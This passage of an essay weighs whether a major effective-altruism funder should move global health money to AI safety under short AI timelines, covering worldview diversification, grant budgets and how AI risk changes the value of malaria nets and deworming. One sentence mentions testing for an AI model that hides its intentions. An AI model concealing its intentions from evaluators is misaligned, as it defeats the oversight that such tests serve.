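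One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, who worked in AI safety operations, went further and wrote that from a near-termist perspective only AI seemed to matter. The contributor expected transformative AI within about 20 years and thought it would either kill everyone or solve all problems, but wrote that people working on other causes seemed to assume their lives in 20 years would look much as they do now. The contributor admitted offering little support for this, and a commenter called the post's talk of a "schism" between AI safety and the rest of the movement too dramatic.

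The funder has since conceded part of the point. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy produced its reports on timelines to inform its longtermist grants. Five years later, Deena Mousa, who works on choosing priorities in global health and wellbeing, invited proposals for work that takes transformative AI into account. Mousa (2026) wrote in *Coefficient Giving RFP* that philanthropy for global health "has historically assumed relative continuity with the past". This inconsistency differs from the one in the numbered premises because it concerns when AI will arrive, and that date is the same for both budgets even if they give different weight to future generations.

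### The same argument about animals

Simnegar (2023) made the same kind of argument for farm animals in *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*. Research partly funded by Open Philanthropy suggested that campaigns against cages for hens do about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities, yet animals received on average only 17% of near-termist money each year. AI risk was also controversial, but it had received most of the longtermist money in 2017, 2019 and 2021. Emily Oehlsen, who then led the health and wellbeing grants, replied that Open Philanthropy estimated the gap at less than a factor of ten, well within the margin of error. Grants for people and for animals had to meet separate standards, and she wasn't sure whether the organisation should try to equalise them.

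Simnegar's argument depends on how much weight a hen's welfare gets relative to a person's. The argument for AI safety doesn't, since it compares human lives with other human lives. But people have counted the hens that leave cages after a successful campaign, while nobody can count the catastrophes that AI safety research has prevented.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if this is the most important century, the next dollar might not do the most good in AI. Karnofsky ended his series with a "call to vigilance" instead of a call to action, because so much was still uncertain and he didn't want people to rush into doing something and then move on. Much of the importance he described also comes from the century's effects on civilisation long after everyone now alive is dead. A donor who cares only about present people can accept his whole argument and still need an estimate of how much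 her money would lower the risk.

Even if the critics are right that some AI safety work saves present lives more cheaply than malaria nets, the near-termist budget shouldn't pay for that work if the longtermist budget already does. If a malaria charity saves a life for $5,000, a longtermist who thinks extinction is 100 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive should be willing to fund AI safety until it costs $500,000 per present life saved. A near-termist would stop at $5,000. If the longtermist budget has enough money to fund everything that meets its standard, it will already have funded every AI project the near-termist would want, and the near-termist can keep buying nets. The organisation's beliefs and budgets would then be consistent, even if the critics' first four premises were all true.

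The charge becomes serious if the AI budget is too small to fund projects that would save present lives for less than the health budget pays. Suppose Open Philanthropy has to reject an AI project that would save lives for $2,000 each, while its health budget pays $5,000 per life. Moving $1 million from health to AI would then save 500 lives instead of 200. Critics need to know how good the best rejected AI projects are, and they can't learn that from lists of the organisation's grants.

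Coefficient Giving's letter contains evidence on both sides. It reports that a shortage of talent and clear strategy held back AI safety in the early years. By early 2025 the main obstacles to technical progress were funding and talent, and the letter describes funding as falling far short of the opportunities across all of the organisation's focus areas. This suggests some good AI projects were going unfunded.

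But the letter also says that the staff who assess grants are short of time. It warns that spending on AI might not rise dramatically in 2026, although nearly every fund had a larger budget and Good Ventures wanted to give faster. More money from the health side would not have removed the limit on staff time. In 2025 the technical safety team made more than 200 grants, averaging under $800,000 each. To spend even $100 million more at that size, it would have had to make about 130 extra grants a year. Larger grants would help only if organisations could use them well. Diminishing returns would also make each additional grant less valuable.

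Berger has accepted part of the principle behind the charge. In the letter he writes that the organisation has historically tried to make the last dollar do equal good within causes "and sometimes across" them, by moving money to whichever does more. A critic can fairly ask why this happens only sometimes, especially now that the 2026 commitments to GiveWell have raised the sums involved. If the AI budget is too small to fund projects that would save the lives of people alive today more cheaply than malaria nets, Berger could transfer money to it and still keep the separate budgets.

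## How Open Philanthropy defends separate budgets

Open Philanthropy's leaders have given several reasons since 2016 for not moving all the money to whichever cause looks best. Some come from moral philosophy and some from doubts about evidence. Another is that the money belongs to two people who want to spend it on both causes.

### Uncertainty and diminishing returns

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky started with the case against his own policy. By his estimate, campaigns for caged hens did 10,000 times as much good per dollar as malaria nets if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, and no good at all if hens don't matter. When estimates vary this much, two causes will rarely have similar expected good per dollar. Open Philanthropy said it was willing to risk achieving nothing if the expected good was high enough, so it would seem to do best by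 putting all its money into one cause.

Karnofsky rejected this for two reasons. He was deeply unsure which worldview to act on, and thoughtful people who knew all the arguments still disagreed. He also thought no single cause could use all the money well. For causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, he guessed that giving ten times as much, beyond some tens of millions of dollars a year, would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose a funder has ten equal sums of money and ten worldviews to choose from. The first sum does 5 units of good if given to the best worldview and 1 unit if given to any other. Giving one sum to each worldview then does 14 units of good, while giving all ten to the best one does 10, because ten times the money accomplishes only twice as much.

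Karnofsky's rule of thumb also applies to two budgets. Suppose a funder has $200 million, and its malaria programme saves one life per $5,000. The funder thinks there is a 50% chance that its AI strategy is sound. If it is, the first $100 million would save 100,000 lives in expectation, and if it isn't, the money would achieve nothing. The first $100 million for AI therefore saves 50,000 lives in expectation, and under the rule the second $100 million adds only about 23% to that.

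| Lives the first $100 million saves if the AI strategy is sound | Expected lives saved if AI gets everything | Expected lives saved if the funder splits the money evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 61,600 | 70,000 |
| 400,000 | 246,400 | 220,000 |

Splitting is better in the first row. The second row differs in only one number, but there the funder should give everything to AI. Giving everything to AI becomes better than an even split when the first $100 million for AI saves lives for less than about $1,160 each, or about 4.3 times as cheaply as the malaria programme. The forum contributor's 2022 estimate of $375 is well below that. Karnofsky accepted this limit, writing that diminishing returns probably don't matter much if one worldview offers opportunities orders of magnitude better than the rest.

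Uncertainty halves the expected benefit of AI work here, but that alone does not favour splitting, because a funder that cares only about the expected number of lives saved can make the same comparison with the lower figure. The case for splitting depends on how quickly returns diminish, and Karnofsky's figure for that is ten years old. Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025, and Berger still named funding as one of the main obstacles to progress.

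Diminishing returns are also a poor reason for fixed budgets. In the first row, the funder could save about 900 more lives than with the even split by giving $67 million to AI and $133 million to malaria, because the last dollar would then do equal good in each cause. Finding that division requires comparing the two causes on one scale, which separate budgets are meant to avoid.

Cotra pointed out in her 2021 interview that diminishing returns explain why longtermists fund both AI safety and biosecurity, but not why a funder would split its money between longtermists and near-termists. If the future is at least ten billion times as large as the present, a longtermist will never think the next dollar should go to malaria nets. Diminishing returns work better as an argument for splitting when a donor counts only people alive today, since the gap between AI safety and malaria nets is then much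 smaller.

### Judging each budget by its own standard

By 2018, Karnofsky had a different argument for separate standards. He expected that if Open Philanthropy measured every grant on one scale, nearly all of its money would go to causes favoured by one worldview. He also thought that a single scale treats some views unfairly. Many near-termists distrust speculative estimates, and a funder can't answer their doubts with another speculative estimate. Multiplying by eight billion people, for example, doesn't give a sceptic a reason to believe that $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by one in 10,000.

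This is a better defence than diminishing returns, but the sceptic still has to spend the money on something. If she gives $1 billion to malaria charities and wants to save as many present lives as she can, she is acting as if the same money would lower the risk from AI by less than one in 41,000. She has no good evidence for that either. She could reply that she would rather be sure of saving 200,000 people than take a small chance of saving everyone, even if the gamble would save more people on average. Many people would agree with her, but Open Philanthropy can't give this reply, because it said it aimed to be neutral about risk.

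### What a fair bargain would require

Karnofsky also imagined people with different values who must agree how to use their money before any of them knows who will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will spend some on each of the others' favourite causes. If ten times as much money accomplishes only twice as much, the rich person gives up at most half of what she could have done for her own cause, while the others gain a great deal. He called this a *veil of ignorance*, a term he borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls.

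The bargain makes sense for people whose values conflict, such as two people who disagree about whether hens matter. It is less clear why two people who both want to save people alive today would need one. They disagree about what AI research achieves, and before learning who was right, they would probably agree to fund whatever turned out to save the most lives.

A bargain might also favour AI. Karnofsky suggested that the rich person should give more to neglected causes, where her money could transform a field. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) notes that global health already has the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and other large funders. In 2018 Karnofsky described an agreement that depends on the risk that civilisation permanently collapses within a century. If that risk turned out to be above some level, longtermist budgets would get more than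 originally planned, and if it turned out to be below some other level, near-termist budgets would get more. Under such a deal, news that AI is likely to arrive soon and be dangerous should move money towards AI.

Cotra liked this approach but pointed out that someone has to decide what the parties would have expected before they learned the facts, and that nobody knows how much danger it would have been reasonable to expect. Her favourite solution was to use what staff at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had believed in about 2010 and give more to whichever worldview had since offered better opportunities than they expected. She thought such agreements might govern about a quarter of the money. By that test, there is a good case for giving AI more, since even Berger has said that for several years he half expected its progress to slow down.

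### Keeping staff in several causes

A funder that works on many causes can change its mind more easily. Karnofsky thought it quite possible that in ten years some worldview would look much stronger than it did in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy would then be glad to have staff and contacts already in place. The organisation's history supports him. If it had allocated all its money according to Berger's doubts about AI, it would have had no experienced AI team when the technology took off.

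But a funder doesn't need a large budget to keep a team. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on a cause, with another one to three people who knew enough to give informed feedback, and he expected rapidly diminishing returns beyond that. This justifies keeping a small health team, or one large enough to expand when needed, but it doesn't explain why the funder gives billions of dollars to malaria charities. The money for GiveWell's recommendations does even less to build a team inside the organisation, because GiveWell does most of the research. Coefficient Giving counts this as an advantage, since it can give much more without hiring many people.

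Karnofsky listed other practical benefits. Staff can apply lessons from one cause to another, and an organisation that knows several causes can advise more kinds of donors. A funder's record is also easier to judge if it makes several long-shot bets. A single bet may fail through bad luck, and the funder may never learn whether it was wise, but a funder that makes ten can hope that at least one or two succeed. These are good reasons for an organisation to have several programmes, though again they don't determine how large each should be.

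Few of these arguments apply to the donor with a million dollars. Karnofsky wrote that worldview diversification made sense for large funders but not for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year. A one-off gift of $1 million is probably too small for diminishing returns to matter much, and she has no staff to retain, so she would need other reasons to split her money.

### A share for straightforward charity

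In 2018 Karnofsky anticipated the critics' main argument. He wrote that reducing catastrophic risks could be justified by its benefits to the current generation alone, and that such work might therefore do well by near-termist standards. He considered a version of near-termism that counted any benefit people could in principle observe within about 50 years, which would include preventing an AI catastrophe in 2045.

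He worried that if near-termists followed their own reasoning, they might leave almost nothing for ordinary charity. He therefore proposed to reserve about 10% of all the capital for *straightforward charity*, which means helping people in ways that don't depend on exotic or speculative claims. In practice, this money would go to GiveWell's recommendations. The share had to be large enough to show a serious commitment. He thought under 1% was clearly too little, and over 50% was clearly too much if less conventional grants seemed likely to do far more good.

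Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't fully explain why this mattered. He said he trusted people more when they made real sacrifices to help the less fortunate, and that without this share, a version of himself who knew less about AI would have distrusted him. Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz, who sat on the board with him, strongly shared his intuition that some such share was important. Other board members mostly gave a different reason, saying that without it they would have been far more nervous that they were deceiving themselves.

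This is the most direct reply to the budget claim, because it would still apply if AI safety saved present lives more cheaply than malaria nets. A funder that has spent years persuading itself that its unusual projects are important might reasonably want to do some good that doesn't depend on its being right. But if the critics are right about the price of AI safety, the money spent on this insurance could have saved more children if it had gone to AI safety instead. The reply also justifies setting aside only a limited share of the budget. When Open Philanthropy first applied the 10% rule, in 2017, it gave $75 million to GiveWell's top charities.

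### Results that people can check

Cotra said the two sides of Open Philanthropy worked differently. The longtermists tried to be good philosophers and accepted strange conclusions if the arguments led there. The near-termists were more like economists, comparing hundreds of possible causes by how many lives each would improve per dollar. She described following an argument all the way to its conclusion as riding "a train going to crazy town", and said the near-termists got off before the stop where only existential risk mattered. She had some sympathy for them, because she got off too, at a later stop.

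She also described a move away from three large budgets towards perhaps ten or twenty smaller ones. Staff would estimate how much good each did in its own terms, then consider qualities that are harder to quantify. These included how soon anyone would know whether the work was succeeding, how easily the staff could fool themselves, and how much the case resembled *Pascal's mugging*. In that thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, it seems to outweigh the loss of the wallet even after you multiply it by the tiny chance that he is honest.

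Cotra gave examples to show that these qualities vary a lot even among projects meant to protect the long-term future. Work to make vaccines faster has fairly good feedback and relies on established experts. Paying an untested person to study machine learning and then try AI safety research does worse on both counts, and bunkers might have even worse feedback. The funder was more comfortable with projects like these when the estimated benefits were higher. So a near-termist budget that prefers checkable results could still include AI safety, if it required higher estimated benefits from the more speculative projects.

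The comparison with Pascal's mugging is weaker if AI could kill people within a few years. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next few decades is far higher than the chance that the stranger will keep his promise. But the chance that a particular donation prevents the catastrophe is still tiny. A malaria net also has only about a one-in-900 chance of saving a life, but a donor who buys a million nets can be confident of saving roughly 1,100 people. AI safety grants don't average out in the same way, because they are all attempts to prevent the same event. Even $1 billion of AI safety work that matched the malaria charity in expected lives saved per dollar would have only about a one-in-41,000 chance of preventing human extinction.

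Short timelines do less to solve the feedback problem. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, people will find out sooner whether it is dangerous, but too late to improve the grants. Even if nothing goes wrong, nobody will know which grants helped. Funders can check smaller things along the way, such as whether a new test catches a model that hides its intentions, or whether AI companies use the test. These checks can show whether a project worked as planned, but not how much it lowered the risk of extinction.

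Funders want feedback partly to improve later grants, and this reason becomes weaker as the deadline approaches. If it takes three years to learn whether a grant worked and transformative AI is five years away, the funder can use the lesson only once. Funders also want feedback to avoid believing bad estimates, and a short deadline doesn't make those estimates any better. It may make self-deception more likely, because people in a hurry check less.

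The strongest objection to this defence is that the health budget also pays for work whose effects are hard to measure. Cotra mentioned Target Malaria, an ambitious attempt on the near-termist side to eradicate the disease. Coefficient Giving calls its policy and research grants in global health riskier than GiveWell's. If the near-termist budget can fund a long shot against malaria, being a long shot is not enough reason to exclude AI safety from it.

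### Berger's reasons

When Open Philanthropy promoted Berger to co-chief executive in 2021, Karnofsky described Berger's causes as "focused on maximizing verifiable impact within our lifetimes". Twenty years earlier, the requirement of verifiable impact and the requirement of impact within our lifetimes would each probably have excluded AI safety from Berger's portfolio. With short timelines, only the first excludes it, because an AI catastrophe in the 2030s would come within most people's lifetimes.

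Berger's case for global health has depended partly on his doubts about how important and tractable AI work was. He now takes rapid AI progress more seriously, which addresses much of his doubt about importance. But he could still doubt that the work is tractable even if he became certain that transformative AI would arrive in 2030.

He also sees some value in diversification for its own sake. In its July 2026 announcement, Coefficient Giving reported that Berger considers GiveWell's safer, better-tested grants a "modestly valuable additional form of worldview diversification". Reid disagrees because he thinks the organisation already accounts for such advantages when it compares how much good the next dollar does in each place. Extending Reid's reasoning to AI would mean that a health budget needs no special protection. The funder would compare how much good the next dollar does in each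 cause, allowing for weak evidence, and spend it where it did more.

### New names for the budgets

When Open Philanthropy promoted Berger in 2021, it stopped calling his side "near-termist" and named it "Global Health and Wellbeing", partly because the new name described the outcomes the work was trying to achieve. The longtermist side later got a similar name, and was called the "Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio" in the autumn 2023 newsletter that announced Berger as sole chief executive. By the end of that year, Open Philanthropy had also dropped "Longtermism" from the name of its community team.

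The most likely reason for the second change is the same as for the first, which is that the name describes what the grants try to achieve or prevent. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, made a similar change around the same time. One of its researchers explained that donors with different worldviews can support the same cause for different reasons, and denied that the motive was public relations.

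In July 2025, Open Philanthropy's website still listed two main portfolios. Global Health and Wellbeing had eight focus areas, from scientific research to farm animal welfare, and Global Catastrophic Risks had four, including biosecurity and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Later that year the organisation renamed its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI". According to *Updating the name of Open Philanthropy's AI program*, the new name better represented the work it intended to fund, which included helping people benefit from AI as well as avoid its dangers.

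When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it reorganised these programmes into funds that other donors could join. This gives it a simple reason to keep outside money in separate budgets, since someone who gives to a fund for air quality expects her money to pay for cleaner air, and the organisation shouldn't move it to AI safety. However, most of the money still comes from Tuna and Moskovitz, who can divide theirs however they like. Coefficient Giving also kept much of the old structure, including a common standard for its global health and wellbeing grants that is separate from its work on AI.

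With the new names, Open Philanthropy made the small concession that a donor can support AI safety without being a longtermist, which Karnofsky had already said in 2018. It did not concede that AI safety is the best use of money for present people, or that longtermism makes no difference to how much it spends on AI safety.

### What the donors want

Open Philanthropy always said that Good Ventures would make the final decision on how to divide its funds. Staff could research the options and summarise their disagreements, but the money belonged to Tuna and Moskovitz. If Open Philanthropy had recommended moving every dollar to AI safety, they might have refused most of its recommendations.

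In 2024 the donors showed that they were prepared to say no. Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of smaller areas, which together received less than 5% of its annual grants, and by default not to enter new causes in the near term. It had declined, for example, to fund research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. Moskovitz explained in the comments that every cause cost him time and energy as well as money, and that this was harder to bear when he lacked conviction. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time, for instance, and was still unconvinced that it should compete with chickens, cows and pigs. (By October 2025, Good Ventures was open to supporting work on digital minds after all.)

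The cuts didn't move money between AI and health. Good Ventures planned to stay in all of its main focus areas, and some of the work it stopped funding was on the AI side. But the cuts show that worldview diversification was never the only rule. A funder that wanted to support every plausible worldview would have had good reason to keep small, neglected causes, where a little money can transform a field. Berger warned that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks.

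Coefficient Giving has separate budgets because its donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, want them. That is a good reply to a critic who blames the staff, but not to one who thinks the donors should want something else. The couple are more open to that criticism than most philanthropists, since they say they want to help others as much as they can with their money.

### The commitments of 2026

The largest commitments to global health came after the funder's leaders had begun to describe transformative AI as possibly close. In a post about its AI and biosecurity work, Coefficient Giving wrote in 2026 that transformative AI "may arrive soon, and the world isn't ready for it". In under a year it also announced these commitments:

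| Announced | What it committed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $175 million | GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 |
| July 2026 | $1 billion, including the $175 million | GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 |
| October 2026 | Any equity from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies | Against Malaria Foundation |
| November 2026 | $1.5 billion | GiveWell's core grants in 2027 |
| November 2026 | $2 billion | GiveWell's malaria grants in 2027 and 2028 |

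Coefficient Giving (2025) explained the first commitment partly by the roughly 50% growth in Good Ventures' assets since the end of 2023 and by the donors' wish to give faster. In July, it said it was raising the commitment to $1 billion mainly because it expected much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and from others. If new donors will soon pay for the cheapest ways to save lives, a funder with cash today can save more people by spending it before they arrive. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions before they can use much larger sums. Coefficient Giving's second reason for spending faster was rapid progress in AI, and its third was the donors' long-standing preference for doing so.

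In November, Reid gave his reasons in a different order. He wrote that the increase was "driven primarily by Dustin and Cari's wish" to spend faster, and supported that wish with the same two arguments about future money and time to grow. His explanation of the faster spending doesn't mention AI, although he called the reasoning "largely the same" as in July. In July and September, the organisation had described the increase as a one-off surge, but it has since committed an average of $1.5 billion a year for three years.

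These are reasons to spend health money sooner, but not to choose health over AI safety. AI safety groups also need time to grow and also expect more money from people who have become rich from AI. The future money is also uncertain. Coefficient Giving wrote in September that the amount depends on the value of some very volatile assets, the share that their owners give away soon, and the share of those gifts that goes to global health and wellbeing. It thought the total was as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero.

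The commitments are larger than Karnofsky's share for straightforward charity can explain. In late 2025, Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion. The $4.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations is about 21% of that total. This is twice the share Karnofsky proposed, but well below half, which he thought would clearly be too much. If their assets keep growing quickly, the share will be smaller.

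The gift of equity to the Against Malaria Foundation is weak evidence about which cause the funder thinks is better, because the gift is meant to avoid a conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in companies that do AI safety or biosecurity work. It also funds work on AI policy, so critics could accuse it of favouring companies in which it owns shares. The foundation explains that Coefficient Giving will give it any such shares immediately so that, by default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest. An AI safety group would have had the same conflict of interest if it had received the shares. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025 for a similar reason. That stake was worth an estimated $500 million by mid-November. The foundation's shares won't produce cash for some time, and nobody knows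 how much they will be worth.

The standard the funder now sets for health grants is a better guide to its priorities. In July it raised the most it will pay to save a year of healthy life from $50 to $100. For a donor who counts years of life, $1 billion of AI safety work now matches the least effective health grants if it lowers the risk of an immediate catastrophe by about one in 36,000. Under the old standard, it had to lower the risk by about one in 18,000.

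Coefficient Giving lowered the standard as part of expanding its global health and wellbeing grants. It sent so much of the extra money to GiveWell's recommendations mainly to bring the two organisations' standards closer together. It explained that if two standards differ, a funder can do more good with the same money by moving some to where the standard is higher, and that failing to do so would be inconsistent with its mission. The critics want it to apply the same rule to AI safety and malaria. Coefficient Giving could reply that estimates for AI are too unreliable to compare in this way, or that its AI team already has as much money as it can use well. The first reply would be more convincing if the organisation said how much it marks down uncertain estimates, and the second if it published the best AI projects it had turned down.

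## What short timelines do to the value of global health spending

Every comparison so far has held the malaria charity's results fixed and varied only what AI safety might achieve. But short timelines could also strengthen the case for AI safety by making nets less cost-effective. If a net saves a two-year-old this year and transformative AI kills everyone in the 2030s, the net will have given the child about ten more years of life instead of 60.

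### What a saved child gains

Suppose that a child saved from malaria would normally live for another 60 years. If the donor is certain that everyone will die in year 10, the gain falls to 10 years. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of that, the child still has an 80% chance of the full 60 years, and the expected gain is:

**0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 years**

AI might also make the child's life longer. If there is a further 20% chance that AI leads to medicine good enough to give the child 100 more years, the sum becomes:

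**0.6 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 58 years**

| What the donor believes | Expected years gained | Cost per year, at $5,000 a life |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes no difference | 60 | $83 |
| 20% chance that everyone dies in year 10 | 50 | $100 |
| The same, plus a 20% chance of 100 more years | 58 | $86 |
| Everyone is certain to die in year 10 | 10 | $500 |

A 20% chance of extinction reduces the value of a bed net by only a sixth, while certain extinction reduces it by five-sixths. At moderate levels of risk, the date of extinction makes little difference. With a 20% chance of extinction in year 5, a child saved by a net gains 49 years on average, compared with 54 years if the same risk falls in year 30.

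A forum commenter reached a much bleaker result by assuming that extinction was certain in five years. He took a saved life to be worth about 40 years normally, so a charity that now saves lives for £5,000 each would have to save them for £625 to do as much good per pound. He thought that treating severe depression, at about £200 for each year of it prevented, looked more promising. If the chance of extinction in five years is 20% instead, the charity only has to save lives for about £4,100 each.

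Nets would also be a better buy than AI safety if extinction were certain, since no grant could prevent it and nets would still give each child they saved ten more years. The case for AI safety over nets is strongest when the danger is large and money can reduce it, but nets keep most of their value then too.

A better future can also outweigh a worse one. In the example, a 25% chance of the longer life would fully make up for the 20% chance of extinction. With the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's model, a chance of less than 1% would be enough. (Lives that long would also raise the value of AI safety.)

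A reader asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *How do effectiveness estimates change if everyone saved dies in 10 years?*, whether these adjustments would change the ranking of charities. One reply suggested treating the risk as an extra discount rate, so that a 20% chance of extinction within 20 years would take about 1% a year off future benefits. The rule is convenient for the first 20 years but goes wrong if the donor keeps applying it. After 60 years it implies a 49% chance of extinction, and the child's expected gain drops to about 44 years. If the danger is concentrated around the arrival of advanced AI, and people who survive that period are safe, the gain is closer to 50 years.

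The reader who had asked the question replied that a uniform discount doesn't help anyone choose between charities. The discount is roughly uniform among charities that save small children, but less so across age groups. If everyone were going to die in year 10, saving a healthy 60-year-old would add about as many years as saving a two-year-old. GiveWell assigns 116 units of value to preventing the malaria death of a child under five and 73 to preventing that of an older person. A donor who expected extinction soon would have less reason to make that distinction.

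### Fast and slow programmes

Some health programmes take much longer than others to benefit people. In *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* (2022), Tristan Cook modelled what this means for funders who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

Cook divided programmes into two kinds. A *fast* programme does all its good at once, such as providing pain relief, or paying people to eat fewer animal products when they will go back to their old diet afterwards. A *slow* programme, such as improving someone's education or an animal welfare law, does some good in its first year and more over many years. Cook thought most of the best near-termist programmes were slow, but that some fast ones would probably beat them if only the first year counted. If funders knew that AGI was a year away,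 and that slow programmes would achieve nothing after it arrived, they should spend everything on fast ones. Cook assumed slow programmes would achieve nothing after AGI because everyone might by then be either dead or living in a world without scarcity.

Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, the model calculates the best amount to spend on fast and slow programmes each year. The funder's unspent money earns interest, and spending on either kind of programme has diminishing returns. Slow programmes build up a stock of benefits that gradually shrinks. The funder may also get a year's warning that AGI is coming, in which case it spends all its remaining money on fast programmes.

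In the main example, Cook assumes a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and 75% by 2061. The best fast programmes do five times as much good as slow ones in the first year but only a quarter as much in the long run. Cook also assumes that money grows at 5% a year, that the funder discounts the future at 3%, and that there is a 50% chance of a warning. The best plan funds both kinds of programme, partly because the funder soon uses up the best slow opportunities. When Cook changed the forecast to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, and nothing else, more of the money went to fast programmes.

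If a slow programme does 1 unit of good in its first year and its benefits fade by 5% a year, it does 20 units in total, while the fast programme does 5. With the 3% discount included, even the first dollar should go to the slow programme unless the chance of AGI arriving is above about 13% a year. At that rate, AGI is more likely than not within five years.

Cook described the model as an illustration, sensitive to its inputs. Cook only weakly endorsed its conclusions that funders should take AGI into account when assessing slow programmes, spend slightly faster, and perhaps prepare to fund fast programmes at short notice. The model covers only global health and animal welfare, so donors can't use it to judge whether either is better than AI safety.

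### When real programmes pay off

Most real programmes don't fit neatly into Cook's two groups. The table sorts several by how soon they help and gives a rough idea of what would remain if everyone died in year 10:

| Programme | When the benefits arrive | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pain relief | Immediately | Nearly everything |
| Malaria nets | Prevent deaths for about two years; the extra years of life and higher earnings follow over decades | About 10 of each saved child's 60 years, and little of the extra income |
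| Childhood vaccines | Prevent deaths mainly over the next few years | Slightly less than for nets |
| Education | Children learn now and earn more as adults | The learning, but few of the earnings |
| Deworming | Higher earnings once treated children grow up | Very little |
| Policy reform | Only after a law passes and officials enforce it | Several years of benefits, or none if the law comes late |

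GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) estimates that a net gives effective protection for around two years. Between 25% and 40% of the benefit in its model comes from children earning more later in life, because malaria can harm the development of children who survive it. GiveWell is wary of relying so much on this benefit because the evidence for it is weak. In Uganda, income makes up 32% of the benefit and prevented deaths make up the rest. GiveWell estimated that the Ugandan programme did 15.5 times as much good as giving people the same money in cash. If AI eliminated all the extra income but the children lived normal lifespans, the programme would still do about 10.5 times as much good as cash, well above GiveWell's current bar of 6.

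Short timelines threaten the value of deworming more than that of malaria prevention, because deworming can lose most of its value whether AI goes well or badly. The treated children never earn the extra money if everyone dies, and they hardly need it if AI makes everyone rich. A child saved from malaria loses out only in the first case, and may gain a great deal in the second.

*Cleo Nardo's quick takes* works through an extreme version of this. It assumes that a child saved at age 5 would live to 80 without superintelligence, but to 1,000 with it, and enjoy a vastly better life for most of that time. Even on a logarithmic scale, where each further gain in lifetime welfare counts for less, saving the child is worth 2.77 units without superintelligence and 12.15 with it. If the chance of superintelligence is 20%, the average is about 4.65, or two-thirds more than without it. On the same scale,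 someone who would live to 1,000 anyway gains almost nothing from a little extra money before superintelligence arrives. A hopeful view of AI therefore favours saving lives over raising incomes, although the result depends heavily on numbers that nobody can check.

### Whether GiveWell's models allow for AI

GiveWell allows for upheaval in general, but its explanation of how it does so doesn't mention AI. GiveWell (2020) discounts future economic benefits by 4% a year. It includes 1.7 percentage points because it expects people to be richer later, and 0.9 because some benefits, such as better nutrition, build on themselves over time. The other 1.4 are for *temporal uncertainty*, the chance each year that something unforeseen, such as a catastrophe or a major change in the economy, stops the benefits from arriving.

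OscarD (2022) argued in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* that 1.4% a year was too low for anyone who took common forecasts of transformative AI (TAI) seriously. Cotra's revised median date of 2040 implies a 3.8% chance of TAI each year, and the median of 2059 from a survey of 738 experts implies 1.9%. GiveWell's 1.4% implies only about a 22% chance of any such disruption, from all causes, over the 18 years to 2040.

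OscarD suggested a total discount rate of 7% for Cotra's timelines and 5% for the survey. Raising the rate to 7% cut the estimated value of deworming charities by about 45%, and raising it to 5% cut the value by 19%. SoGive, a charity evaluator, found that a one-percentage-point increase in the rate lowered one deworming charity's rating from 13.5 to 11 times as good as cash. According to OscarD's companion post, *GiveWell misuses discount rates*, other programmes were much less sensitive to the rate because more of their benefit comes from preventing deaths, which GiveWell did not discount.

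The commenter MichaelStJules pointed out that AI might take years to change life in the poorest countries, even if it arrived on the forecast dates. He also thought saved lives should be discounted by the chance that AI kills people, not the chance that it arrives, because the beneficiaries might live longer and better if it goes well. OscarD thought these were good points.

This makes a large difference to the rate. Answering a question called *Curious if GWWC takes into account existential risk*, a researcher at Giving What We Can calculated that Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over a century comes to about 0.2% a year. Many people now expect far more of the danger to fall in the next two decades, but even a 20% chance of extinction in that time is about 1% a year, just over a quarter of the rate OscarD derived from Cotra's forecast. A donor should apply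 something like OscarD's rate to a child's future earnings and the lower extinction rate to the child's life.

GiveWell thanked OscarD for the post, an entry in a contest for critics, and later paid Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, to review its discount rate. The 2023 review recommended raising the rate slightly, to 4.3%, because of faster economic growth. It kept the 1.4% for temporal uncertainty, which was within the 0.1% to 2.3% range that other organisations linked to effective altruism used for existential risk. It also reported that GiveWell discounted health benefits only for temporal uncertainty, whereas GiveWell's 2020 note had said that it didn't discount prevented deaths. Joshi, who wrote SoGive's review, had already complained that GiveWell applied this part of the rate inconsistently. This matters little for nets, because a discount of 1.4% a year reduces the value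 of preventing a death within two years by less than 3%.

GiveWell's discount rate was apparently still 4% in January 2026. That month, *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) also recommended 4.3% and stressed how uncertain all the inputs were.

One donor asked GiveWell how its recommendations would change if he cared only about the next five years, or discounted the future by about 10% a year. GiveWell replied that a 10% rate would lower its estimates for all four top charities but that it didn't expect its list to change. This doesn't address the five-year case. GiveWell would apply the 10% rate to future earnings, but a donor who counted only the next five years would also count at most five years of each saved child's life. For that donor, the four charities might still be the best ways to save lives but look much worse compared with something like pain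 relief.

### Whether AI makes other causes useless

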